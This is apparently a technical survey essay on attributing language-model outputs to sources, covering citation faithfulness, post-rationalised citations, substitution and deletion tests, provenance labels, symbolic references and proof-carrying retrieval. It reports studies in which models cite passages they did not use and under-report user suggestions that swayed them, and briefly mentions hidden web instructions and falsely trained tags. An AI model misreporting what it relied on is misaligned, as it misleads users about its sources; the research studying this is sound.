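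In one mismatch, a footnote cites p although the model took "Tromsø" from r. For the opposite mismatch, suppose the context contains f and the sentence "Orrin Labs sponsors the Tromsø marathon." A model might well guess from the marathon sentence that the company is based in Tromsø. That sentence would then have caused the answer without supporting it, since companies also sponsor events in cities where they are not based.

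*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also had a causal effect on the statement. By this definition, a footnote to the marathon sentence would be unfaithful, even though it would accurately identify what the model used.

### How researchers score citations

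*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) defines support through a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s, interpreted at time t, is attributable to the passages P that the system provides with it if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

The statement has to make sense by itself before anyone can apply the test. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The judge first expands this into a full claim that names Harrison and the album. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph supports the claim, although a reader has to calculate his age from the two dates.

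Judges can disagree about how much background knowledge a reader may use when deciding whether a source supports a statement. For example, running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support a total of 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings* only if the reader knows that these films make up the trilogy. AIS does not test whether the source is right, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures.

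The claim that Lind's company is based in Tromsø is attributable to {f, r} and to {f, p}, which are also the query's minimal witnesses. The claim is not attributable to r alone, although {r} can be a witness for a model that answers "Tromsø" without f.

Researchers usually summarise the quality of an answer's citations with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. Take this answer:

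> Mara Lind founded Orrin Labs [f]. The company is based in Tromsø [f][p]. It makes sensors. It employs 40 people.

Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 2/3. The exception is f, which contains nothing about Tromsø. Two of the four statements have support, so recall is 1/2. Worledge and colleagues use "attribution recall" for something else, the share of all supporting sources that the answer cites. For the sentence about Tromsø this is also 1/2, since the answer does not cite r. A reader can check the sentence with one good source, but a scheme to pay authors would need all of them.

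Human judges can decide what counts as support, but many evaluations use a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether a statement follows from a passage. The scores can mislead even as measures of support. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which the user had already supplied, but not for "three months". Such citations can raise an answer's precision without helping the reader.

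Neither number depends on how the model arrived at its answer. If one model takes "Tromsø" from r, another takes it from p, and both cite p, they get the same scores. The same limit applies to much of the work on better citations. *GenProve* (2026) trains a model to identify individual source sentences and how each one relates to the claim, such as by inference. It outperformed the systems it was compared with, but the score measures how accurately a model locates evidence, not whether the model used that evidence to produce its answer.

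### Moving a citation without changing the answer

Some systems write an answer first and then search for documents that support it. Their citations cannot be faithful, because the model did not have the documents when it wrote the answer. Other systems give the model the documents first and have it cite them as it writes. Wallat and colleagues suspected that these models also sometimes answer from memory and then attach a passage that seems to match. They call this post-rationalisation.

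Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. The model answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to a different document and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports no claim without its context, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

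This experiment had no control condition. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one by measuring how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and planted four words at a time. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

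When the researchers planted words in passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. The control rate is almost necessarily zero, because removing the planted words restores the original context and the model was set to give the same output for the same input.

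The control mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of the altered passage gives a rate of 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, since the researchers had picked passages that the answer cited. That count therefore can't show whether the planted words attracted citations. Counting only citations attached to the relevant sentence gives an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues describe checking the relevant statement, so their 55% may not have this problem, but they did not measure a baseline.

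Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. I would claim only that planting four words in a passage can change about one citation in seven. The model may have learned from the article that Ledger played the Joker and then chosen its citation by matching words. In that case the original citation was faithful and only the second was wrong. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

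Some evidence suggests that models choose citations separately from answers. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied a model's internal computations and found that a citation can come from a heuristic process that runs alongside the one that generates the answer. If so, there is no obvious reason why training a model to find correct answers would improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None had a detectably lower rate than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the set of web pages. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points. However, the agents had learned to run their own searches, and the experiment gave them a fixed set of passages instead.

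Citations also vary by chance. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how a document's presentation affects whether a search agent cites it, regenerated 120 answers. The decision to cite a particular source changed in 15% of them. If an experiment samples only one answer before an edit and one after, this variation could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

### Changing the fact in the sources

A more direct way to find out whether a model used its sources is to change their contents, which resembles a test for where-provenance. If someone replaces "Tromsø" with "Bergen" in both r and p, the query returns "Bergen" because it copies the city from those rows. A language model that still answers "Tromsø" must have got it from somewhere else.

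In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied this test to dates and other numbers. They found a number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classified an answer as coming from the context if it gave the new number and from memory if it gave the old one. When asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 and cited two of the edited passages, even though they gave 1866. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model repeated the false date.

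Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classified answers came from memory. The rate was lowest for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and highest for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it broadly rose with size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for answers from the context. A reader therefore couldn't tell the two apart by whether they had a citation.

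These percentages depend on how implausible the false number is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 4.6%. It rose to 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the passages when they contained the true date. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to contradictory evidence. The largest Qwen model often repeated the false date but added that the source might be wrong, and the researchers counted these answers as coming from the context.

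Small leaks also affect the measured rate. An earlier version of the experiment left passage titles unedited, so "2016" remained visible to the model in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" after the researchers had changed the date in the text below. Correcting this and excluding questions that contained the value cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could identify which answers a model had written from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a natural language inference model scored between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on which model had written the answers. Three other inference models did little better. The researchers attribute the low scores to the answering models' tendency to cite passages that agree with what they have already written.

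That explains well why such checks would fail in ordinary use. With unedited passages, the citation really would support the answer, so even a perfect checker would have no reason to reject it. But it doesn't explain this result, because the edits had removed the original number from every passage. None of the 35 answers Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory agreed with the cited text, and a checker that compared the numbers should have caught them all. The experiment shows that these inference models overlook wrong dates.

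Deletion did not work well either. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and ContextCite scored 0.51 in a test on one model. Duplicate passages and the model's own memory can both hide the effect of removing a passage.

The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the context, and averaged 0.79. They mainly detect whether the model already knew the answer, not whether it used that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of those 220, or 87%. The probe that Brink and colleagues trained on hidden states gave almost the same figure for questions that a model could answer from either source. The agreement between such different methods is encouraging, but they used different questions and the close match may be a coincidence.

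The substitution test changes every copy of the fact at once, so it can show whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory, but not whether it came from r or from p.

### Comparing citations with deletions

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, set out to compare the documents a model cites with the documents whose removal changes its output. Their system gives ten documents to Qwen2.5-3B, removes one at a time and runs the model again. Each document gets the score

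φ = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations),

where both changes range from 0 to 1. A document can then be cited and influential, cited but weak, uncited but influential, or neither.

In the worked example, a user asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identifies both as American and cites exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. According to the scores, one of those documents had only weak influence, while seven documents that the model did not cite were influential.

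The example is weaker than it looks. The average score across the ten documents was 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, so even the cited document labelled weak must have scored at least 0.65. It counts as weak because the cut-off is normally the median of the ten scores. Removing almost any document changed most of the wording, which may mean only that a small model phrases its answer differently whenever its input changes. Such a change would affect the score even if the answer were still "yes".

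Faizan and Alharthi also ran their system on 7,405 questions without the removals, which would have required 11 runs per question. This larger run therefore provides no evidence about which sources the model used. The model's citations matched the benchmark's list of evidence with an average score of 71.55%, and 53.53% of its answers were right.

### Asking models what they relied on

One could also ask the model which sources it used. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, told models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". They then checked these reports with a deletion test. Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure" and the model answers X. The researchers asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model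 gave X at most once, and as not influential if it gave X three or four times. They excluded cases where it gave X twice. If the model had not answered X in the first place, they also counted the suggestion as not influential.

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. Nine of the models reported only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. Among the newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 reported 10% and GPT-6.1-sol 17%. GPT-5 mini reported 71%, but it also reported as influential 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, the measure used in the study, averages the share of influential suggestions that a model reports and the share of other suggestions that it leaves out. For GPT-5 mini this gives (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53, while random guessing gives 0.50. The best frontier model scored 0.66.

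Zhou and colleagues took a model's own answers, used the repeated runs to determine whether the information had affected them, corrected only the final line, and trained the model on the result. This raised the scores of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Part of the gain comes from easy cases, since a model rarely gives a wrong answer that a user suggested unless the suggestion influenced it. When the researchers counted only answers that agreed with the suggestion, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77.

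The effect of training depends on what it covers. A model trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning scored 0.74 on the reasoning but 0.50 on the final answer, which is the part users see. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting its use of search results and other tool outputs. Training on four kinds of information, including retrieved passages, partly carried over to other kinds. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages that another group had written to argue for wrong answers to science questions.

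The training labels also inherit the weakness of deleting one source at a time. With f, r and p in the context, a model trained on these labels would learn to credit neither r nor p. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with several sources, but those sources supported different answers.

### Matching an output to the training data

The training documents that support an output can also differ from the ones the model used. The simplest way to look for a source in the training data is to search for phrases from the output. Searching trillions of tokens from start to finish would be slow, but software can build an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. A binary search of the index then finds all copies of a phrase. For a collection of 15 trillion tokens, this takes about 44 comparisons.

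The search can show that a phrase occurs in the data, but not that the model copied it. Suppose a model writes "Orrin Labs is based in Tromsø." The words "based in Tromsø" are in both r and p, so the match does not show which of them the model used, if either. The phrase could also have come from a retrieved document, or the model could have put common words together without copying any passage. A long match makes coincidence much less likely, but if the training data contains many copies of a passage, the match does not identify the ones that affected the model.

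Worledge and colleagues call an output memorised only if it exactly matches a training document and that document strongly influenced it. They point out that researchers often check only for the match because estimating influence takes a lot of computation. A match found after the output is generated is also weaker evidence than a quotation that software inserts from a known document, since the software can record where the quotation came from.

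An exact match also does not guarantee support. The sentence "It is a myth that Orrin Labs is based in Tromsø" contains the claim word for word but means the opposite. A model could also learn where Orrin Labs is based from a document that calls the city "the largest town in northern Norway", and then produce an output that shares no phrase with that document.

### Invented articles

To test methods that must handle paraphrase, researchers need to know which training documents contain the relevant fact. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, made this possible by inventing the facts. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and other things that do not exist. They trained nine open models further on the FakeWiki text and then asked them questions about it. Because the articles are fictional, a model that answers correctly almost certainly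 learned the answer from this text.

They also wrote several versions of each article. Some paraphrase it, and others put the same facts in a new setting. Still others, which they call anti-documents, keep the topic, the names and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions. A method based on word similarity will tend to rank an anti-document highly, even though the document does not support the right answer. The questions come in a plain form and four altered forms, including an indirect version and one surrounded by irrelevant text.

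A method succeeds on a question if it ranks any valid version of the source article among its top ten documents. Averaged over all models and forms of question, the best of eleven text-search methods succeeded 37.3% of the time. Li and colleagues trained a ranking model on examples that included anti-documents as wrong answers, and it succeeded 52.2% of the time. On the altered questions, it beat the best search method by an average of 13.2 percentage points. So a system can learn, to some extent, to rely less on shared wording.

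The benchmark scores methods on whether they find documents that support an output. The original article and its paraphrases all count as correct, regardless of which one the model learned the fact from. Removing the original from the training data might not change the model's answer, because the paraphrases would remain. Anti-documents never count as correct, but a model trained on one that changes a fact might repeat the change, and the anti-document would then be the real source of the answer. Li and colleagues describe the question of which documents caused an output as complementary, and leave it to methods that estimate influence.

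### When support is enough

A journalist who wants to know whether Orrin Labs is in Tromsø can open the press report and decide whether to trust the newspaper. If the report is reliable, the claim is justified however the model produced it. This is a strong defence of ordinary citations, and AIS works well for this kind of checking. Worledge and colleagues recommend corroborative attribution alone for question answering and fact checking, where a few good sources are usually enough.

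The defence assumes that the reader opens the source and can judge it. Wallat and colleagues are more worried about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may have to trust that the system used them properly. Support also doesn't prevent selective citation. Suppose the context contains f, r, p and the notice that Orrin Labs has moved out of Tromsø. A model that answers "Tromsø" from memory and then looks for a matching passage could cite r and ignore the notice, and the citation would pass an entailment check. A reader who learned that the model hadn't used r still wouldn't know about the notice, but would have a good reason to read the other documents.

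Which sources the model used also affects how much its answer adds to what the reader already believes. If a user suggests "Tromsø" and the model agrees, the agreement is some evidence for that answer if the model would have given it without the suggestion, but none if the model was only repeating the user. The reader can't tell from a citation to the registry which of these happened.

Some purposes require knowing which sources the model used, whether or not they support the output. Someone who has asked a developer to delete their data wants to know whether the model still depends on it, and finding another document that supports the same output would not show whether it does. Paying authors for their contribution also requires knowing whose work the model used.

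Other tasks need both kinds of attribution. A developer trying to stop a model from repeating a false claim has to find documents that both make the claim and influence the model. Influence estimates alone can point to documents with unrelated content, and the model may keep repeating the claim after those are removed. Worledge and colleagues describe a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer wants to know whether the model borrowed clauses from contracts written for another state, which depends on the sources the model used. The lawyer also has to check the draft against current local law, and the best source for that may be a statute passed after the model's training ended.

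## Recording provenance while the output is produced

Deletion tests and citation checks begin after the model has answered. An eager database system doesn't need them because it attaches provenance to every row as the query runs. One could try the same with a language model by labeling each source item, passing the labels through the computation with the text, and reading the labels on the answer.

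### Why the labels spread to everything

Security researchers already record provenance while output is produced, using information-flow control. The system gives each input a label such as "confidential" or "untrusted" and follows fixed rules to label every result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planner for AI agents in which a model's response carries the labels of every message and tool description the model received. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through language models an open problem and states that, for now, one can only assume that the output has the labels of all the inputs.

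To produce a token, a model combines information from all the earlier tokens, with weights that may be tiny but are normally not zero. A rule that merges the labels of any numbers the model combines therefore gives the first token of the answer every label in the context. The next token also depends on the whole context, so it gets every label too. If the context holds f, r, p and 97 sentences about fishing quotas, the recorded lineage of "Tromsø" is all 100 sentences.

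The labels also accumulate when an agent reuses its own output. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, keeps one label for each file's entire contents and adds the labels of a command's inputs to its outputs. A one-line note that an agent writes after reading 100 documents would carry the labels of all 100, and so would anything the agent later computes from the note.

### Dependency provenance

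Saying that an output depends on everything in the context is correct but useless. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) defines dependence precisely: part of an output depends on part of an input if changing the input part may change the output part. Suppose each part of the input has a label. A way of labelling outputs is dependency-correct if, whenever two inputs differ only in parts labelled c, their labelled outputs also differ only in parts labelled c. Changing the input parts labelled c therefore cannot affect any part of the output without that label. Putting every label on every part of the output always satisfies this definition.

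Some correct labellings are more informative than others. For example, a function of two numbers, x and y, might return y if x is 0 and x + 1 otherwise. Labelling the result with both x and y is always correct. A more informative labelling uses both when x is 0 and only x otherwise, because y affects the result only when x is 0.

No algorithm can find the smallest correct set of labels for every query in this language. Such an algorithm could also determine whether a query always returns the same answer, which is undecidable. The tracking rules therefore attach too many labels rather than too few. A sum gets the labels of everything added. The result of an "if" gets the labels of both the condition and the branch taken. Subtracting a table from itself always leaves an empty table, yet the rules give that empty table every label in the original.

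Dependency provenance covers individual values, including those that the query only compares. In one example, a query averages the molecular weights of the proteins in each chemical reaction, and one average is negative. That average depends on the weights that went into it and on the identifiers that the query matched, since changing an identifier could put a different protein in the group. It does not depend on the proteins' names, but lineage includes them because it consists of whole rows.

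The definition also handles r and p better than deleting one item at a time, which gives both a score of zero. Take the yes-or-no question of whether Tromsø is in the result, with f, r and p all present, and suppose the label on "yes" included neither r nor p. If r is deleted, the answer is still "yes", but it now depends on p and must carry p's label. Deleting r would therefore change an output that lacked r's label, which the definition forbids. So every correct labelling includes f and at least one of r and p.

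The smallest labels for this input are {f, r} and {f, p}, the same as the minimal witnesses. Each comes from a program that checks one source for the city and checks the other only if the first is missing. This function is a counterexample to Cheney, Ahmed and Acar's conjecture that every function has a single minimal labelling.

For a language model, the size of the smallest correct label depends on what counts as the output. Changing almost any word of the context shifts the next token's probabilities slightly, so if the output is the list of probabilities, the label may have to include the whole context. If the output is only the word "Tromsø", a much smaller label is probably correct, but nobody has a practical way to find that label and prove it correct.

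Researchers have tried to shrink the labels by estimating which inputs affect the output. *GIF* (2026) slightly changes the numbers that represent each span of the prompt and measures how much the output distribution changes. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) sorts what happens to each input of a model call into 25 categories, such as "translation" and "ignored", and assumes that an input it cannot classify reaches the output. Both give finer labels than the whole context, but they again infer provenance from observed behaviour.

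*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes another remedy, by Siddiqui and co-workers, which finds the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone. A strictly correct label for the new response would still cover all the original messages, even though the model received only the selected ones, because the selection depended on all of them. Suppose the selection keeps f and r and drops c, the notice that Orrin Labs has moved out of Tromsø. Had c been worded differently, the selection might have kept it and the answer might have changed, so the label would need to include c.

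### Pointers and extracted quotations

Exact records are possible if the model writes less of the output itself. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave models structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and prompted them to write references to fields instead of values. Given the rows about Lind's company, a model would write "Orrin Labs is based in" followed by a reference to `p.city`. A parser would then look up the field and print "Tromsø".

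This is true where-provenance because the parser copied the word on the screen from the city cell of p. If somebody changes that cell to "Bergen" and renders the text again, the word changes too. References can also include arithmetic. For example, a team's half-time score can be the sum of references to its first-quarter and second-quarter points, so the record covers a number that doesn't appear in the data.

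Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games. The references fitted their sentences in 99.77% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. Searching the finished text for values that matched a field was right in only 35.40% and 46.10% of cases, presumably because the same small numbers recur throughout a table of basketball statistics. These percentages measure support, meaning whether the model chose a suitable field. The where-provenance is always correct, even when the field is unsuitable. If two players scored 12 points each and the model refers to the wrong one, the printed 12 still came from that player's cell.

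The method somewhat reduced the quality of output from 2023 models. Biographies were about as good as those written without it once the prompt included examples, but basketball summaries were somewhat worse. On 32 questions about company finances, with no examples in the prompt, the share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66% for GPT-3.5 and from 94% to 88% for GPT-4. In a test with 60 people, those who could see the references took 20% less time to decide whether a summary contained an error, but they were no better at finding errors.

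Software can treat quotations in the same way. The model returns a document's identifier and the positions where the quotation starts and ends, and the software copies the characters in between. This identifies exactly which source the words came from, even if several sources contain them.

The words around a reference have no such record. A model could write "Orrin Labs has never had an office in" before the reference to `p.city`, and the sentence would be false even though the city is correctly sourced. The record also doesn't show why the model chose p over r. Under the rules for dependency provenance, the result of an "if" carries the labels of its condition. Here the model's choice of field acts as the condition, and that choice may depend on anything in the context. So although the where-provenance of "Tromsø" is a single cell, its safe dependency label is still the entire context.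 If a web page in the context contained a hidden instruction to prefer press reports, the record would show `p.city` but not the instruction.

### Programs that a tracked engine runs

A model can also write a program and have software that records provenance run it. Given the question about Lind and the column names, the model might write the SQL query from the first section. ProvSQL would then run the query and return Tromsø with the label *fr + fp*. Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) found in *ProvSQL* that their test queries on databases of several gigabytes took about two to three times as long in total with tracking as without it.

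If the model sees the column names but none of the rows, the rows can affect the answer only when the query runs. The polynomial then shows exactly which deletions would remove Tromsø from the answer, provided the query stays the same. This guarantee no longer holds if the model sees some rows before it writes the query, since those rows may have influenced the query.

The provenance also depends on which query the model writes. If the model added the condition `o.source = 'press'`, the query would return the same city with the label *fp*, and a pointless self-join could add rows to the provenance that don't affect the answer. The user can notice such things by reading the query, but has nothing comparable to read when a model answers directly.

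Many practical systems call a model in the middle of a tracked computation. *LLM-Powered Proactive Data Systems* (Zeighami, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the average settlement in police misconduct cases. A model identifies the relevant cases and extracts the amounts, and SQL computes the average. The database can record exactly which amounts went into the average, but the link from each amount to a document depends on the model.

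The coarse label does little harm here if each call reads a single case file. An average of 40 settlements then traces back to 40 files, whereas it would trace back to the whole archive if one call read everything. Zeighami and colleagues recommend splitting large tasks into small calls to improve accuracy, and doing so also narrows the provenance. However, if the model overlooks a settlement, the provenance of the average lists the 39 amounts that SQL used and does not show that one is missing. Even without a model, the provenance of some calculations is not yet clearly defined for every kind of label. Sen, Maniu and Senellart therefore set aside queries that aggregate other aggregates, such as the highest of several agencies' average settlements.

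The facts themselves may come from a model too. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes NeSy-RAG, a system by Gann and Gertz that turns retrieved passages into programs in the logic language Prolog. Running a program produces a trace that links each reasoning step to its sources. But if the model misread p and wrote that Orrin Labs is in Bergen, the trace would still correctly identify the press report as the source of that wrong fact.

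### A search step before the model

Retrieval adds a selection step, so deleting a document from the context can have a different effect from deleting it from the corpus (the collection being searched). Suppose a search passes the two best-matching documents to the model, and documents f, r and p rank in that order. The model receives f and r and answers "Tromsø". Deleting r from the context leaves the model with only f, while deleting r from the corpus moves p up into second place, so the model receives f and p.

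The two deletions can disagree in either direction. In the table's second row, the question names Orrin Labs, so f is unnecessary. The third-ranked document is c, the notice about the move.

| Ranking | Retrieved | r deleted from the context | r deleted from the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, r, p | f, r: "Tromsø" | f: no city | f, p: "Tromsø" |
| r, p, c | r, p: "Tromsø" | p: "Tromsø" | p, c: "Tromsø" disappears |

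Both tests are sound. A reader who wants to know what the model relied on should delete parts of the context, as ContextCite and BLIP do, but a publisher who wants to know what would happen if it withdrew a page needs to delete that page from the corpus and run the search again.

Top-k search, which returns the k best matches, is also not monotone. An irrelevant page that matches the question's wording can push a useful document out of the list. Even if the language model were monotone, the whole system would not be, so a search for a small witness in the corpus could get stuck.

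If each document's score is fixed, a formula can still describe the whole system. With the ranking f, r, p and room for two, p reaches the context only if it is present and f or r is absent. In the notation with a bar for absence, its label after the search is *p(f̄ + r̄)*, while f and r keep their own labels. If the model behaves like the query, its answer has the label *fr + fp* in terms of what it received. Putting the new label in place of p gives

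*fr + fp(f̄ + r̄) = fr + fpr̄*,

because *f·f̄* = 0. When all three documents are present, r̄ is 0 and only *fr* remains, which matches the actual run. When r is deleted from the corpus, the formula leaves *fp*.

Many search methods weight a word by how rare it is in the corpus, so deleting one document slightly shifts all the scores. Wang and Wu prove that the top k documents stay the same if no score changes by more than ε and the gap between the last document included and the first one excluded is greater than 2ε. For example, if those two documents score 0.80 and 0.70, every score can shift by up to 0.04 without changing the top k. The result doesn't cover deleting one of the top k documents, which opens a place for another however large the gap.

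### Polynomials chain and scores do not

The step that replaced p with a longer expression works for any sequence of tracked queries. If one query builds a table and another reads it, each row of the table has a polynomial. Substituting these polynomials into the provenance of the final result expresses it in terms of the original sources. Green and colleagues' theorem about evaluating polynomials guarantees the same outcome as tracking the whole sequence at once.

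Attribution scores lack this property in general. Suppose r and p turn out to be notes that both come from a single press release d. The final answer then needs f and d. Substituting d for r and p in the polynomial gives *fd + fd = 2fd*, which correctly shows that deleting either f or d removes the answer. The natural way to chain scores is to multiply d's score for each note, which is 1, by that note's score for the answer, and add the products:

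| Score | Chained: f | Chained: d | Correct: f | Correct: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one item at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three go wrong because the separate scores for r and p don't measure the effect of removing both together. Chaining works if each step adds up the separate effects of its inputs, but "and" and "or" don't behave this way. Recursive attribution can still help find sources in long conversations, as the *Tokengeist* experiments showed, but its scores may differ from those obtained by testing the original sources directly.

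### Training a model to name its source

Mixing is much harder to avoid in training than in a short context, since every document adjusts the same weights. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, tried to build provenance into the model by teaching it to report which dataset an answer came from. They gave each dataset a tag, a special token added to the model's vocabulary, and used every training example in two forms. The ordinary form pairs a question with its answer. The other puts a debugging signal before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training on both forms together teaches the model to add a tag when a developer includes the signal and to answer normally otherwise.

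They tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B with five datasets, including one about invented authors and one of medical questions. Four were used for instruction tuning and the fifth for later reinforcement learning. On held-out questions, the models produced the right tag 95.89% and 95.68% of the time, averaged over the datasets. A separate classifier with about one billion parameters, trained to guess the dataset, scored 97.95% and 98.57%.

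The classifier scored well without access to the workings of the model that wrote the answer, so a high score on this test doesn't require any information about what that model used. The held-out questions were not in the training data either, and the "right" tag for each is the dataset it was drawn from. A question about a patient's symptoms resembles those in the medical dataset even if the model learned to answer it from other data.

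Mo and colleagues offer further tests as evidence that the tags reflect more than this. When they turned two datasets into multiple-choice questions and had the model answer with a single letter, tagging stayed accurate, while methods that compare the answer's text with the training data failed. But the model could still have derived the tag from the question. It also gave the right tag for all 576 reworded questions about the invented authors, but those authors all shared one tag. A version with 199 author tags outperformed the text-matching methods and the classifier, though the questions may well have made the author easy to identify there too.

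For questions that needed facts from two tagged sources, the researchers sampled ten outputs per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, with no penalty for wrong tags. Llama-3-8B succeeded 99.60% of the time and Qwen-3-8B 99.76%, but they answered only 30% and 21% of these questions correctly. A wrong answer does not necessarily come from the sources that would have supported the right one. The tags probably follow the topic of the question, since they were right almost every time even though most answers were wrong.

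A predicted tag is a learned output that the model generates like any other token. Nothing ties it to the computation that produced the answer, although Mo and colleagues describe their mechanism as "exact". In the basketball experiment, by contrast, the parser logs copying that it performs itself. DebugLM's training labels are also based on dataset membership, with no test of whether the dataset affected the answer. If r and p were in two datasets with different tags, the obvious way to check a tag would be to retrain without one of the datasets, but the experiments did not include this.

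The tags may still help developers decide where to look first when a model misbehaves. Adding a dataset's tag to the prompt also made the models refuse nearly all questions of that dataset's kind and hardly any others. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that applying the method to a finished model requires further training, that it may not scale to millions of overlapping sources, and that someone could train a model to give false tags.

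### Proof-carrying retrieval

Wang and Wu's proposal, Proof-Carrying Algebraic-Geometric Retrieval, lets learned components, such as a language model or a similarity search, suggest and rank facts, but it certifies a fact only if a source states it or fixed rules derive it from stated facts. Every derived fact comes with a proof, a tree that leads from the source passages through the rules to the conclusion. Finding a proof may take a long time, but checking one takes time proportional to its size.

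In the Lind example, the certified facts could be *f*, which links the founder to the company, and *r* and *p*, which each give the company's city. A rule combines the two kinds of fact to derive the city of the founder's company. The derived fact has the provenance *fr + fp*, so if the registry withdraws its entry, *r*, the system can keep the derived fact because *f* and *p* still support it.

Wang and Wu's main theorem states that no change to the search method, the ranking or the language model can put an uncertified fact among the certified ones. They admit that this follows almost immediately from the design, since a fact enters only after a proof check. Engineers can therefore replace any learned component without re-examining the guarantee. A companion theorem describes which certified facts a search will miss. Either the search started in the wrong place, the fact was too many steps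 away, or the permitted kinds of path did not lead to it.

The weak point is entering facts from text, which usually involves a language model. Wang and Wu distinguish between a passage stating something and a model reporting that it does. Before a fact is entered, they require an independent check and a record of the passage's location and its hash, a short code that reveals any later change to the text. They also recommend measuring how often the check fails. If another model does the checking, however, the proofs depend on how that model interprets the sources.

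The rules are positive, so they can only add facts. Even with the notice c in the database, the rule would still derive Tromsø from f and r, and the fact would remain certified until somebody withdrew r and p or extended the system to handle contradictions. Wang and Wu outline such extensions but leave them out of the core design. They call the work "entirely theoretical", and no experiment shows that the added machinery improves answers enough to justify writing the schema and rules.

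Even a full implementation would certify only the material that goes into the context. The prose a language model writes from this material can still misstate a certified fact or draw on the model's weights. To preserve the provenance of facts in the output, the system would have to insert them itself, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' parser does with values, and leave the model to write only the text between them.

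## Exact provenance through training

A training run computes a set of weights from a table of examples, so one can treat it as a query over the training data. If every example had a source label and every training step had rules for combining labels, each weight would have an expression that gave its value after any deletion of examples, without retraining. Such expressions exist for a few simple kinds of model, using rules that come from database queries that add up numbers.

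### Labels inside a sum

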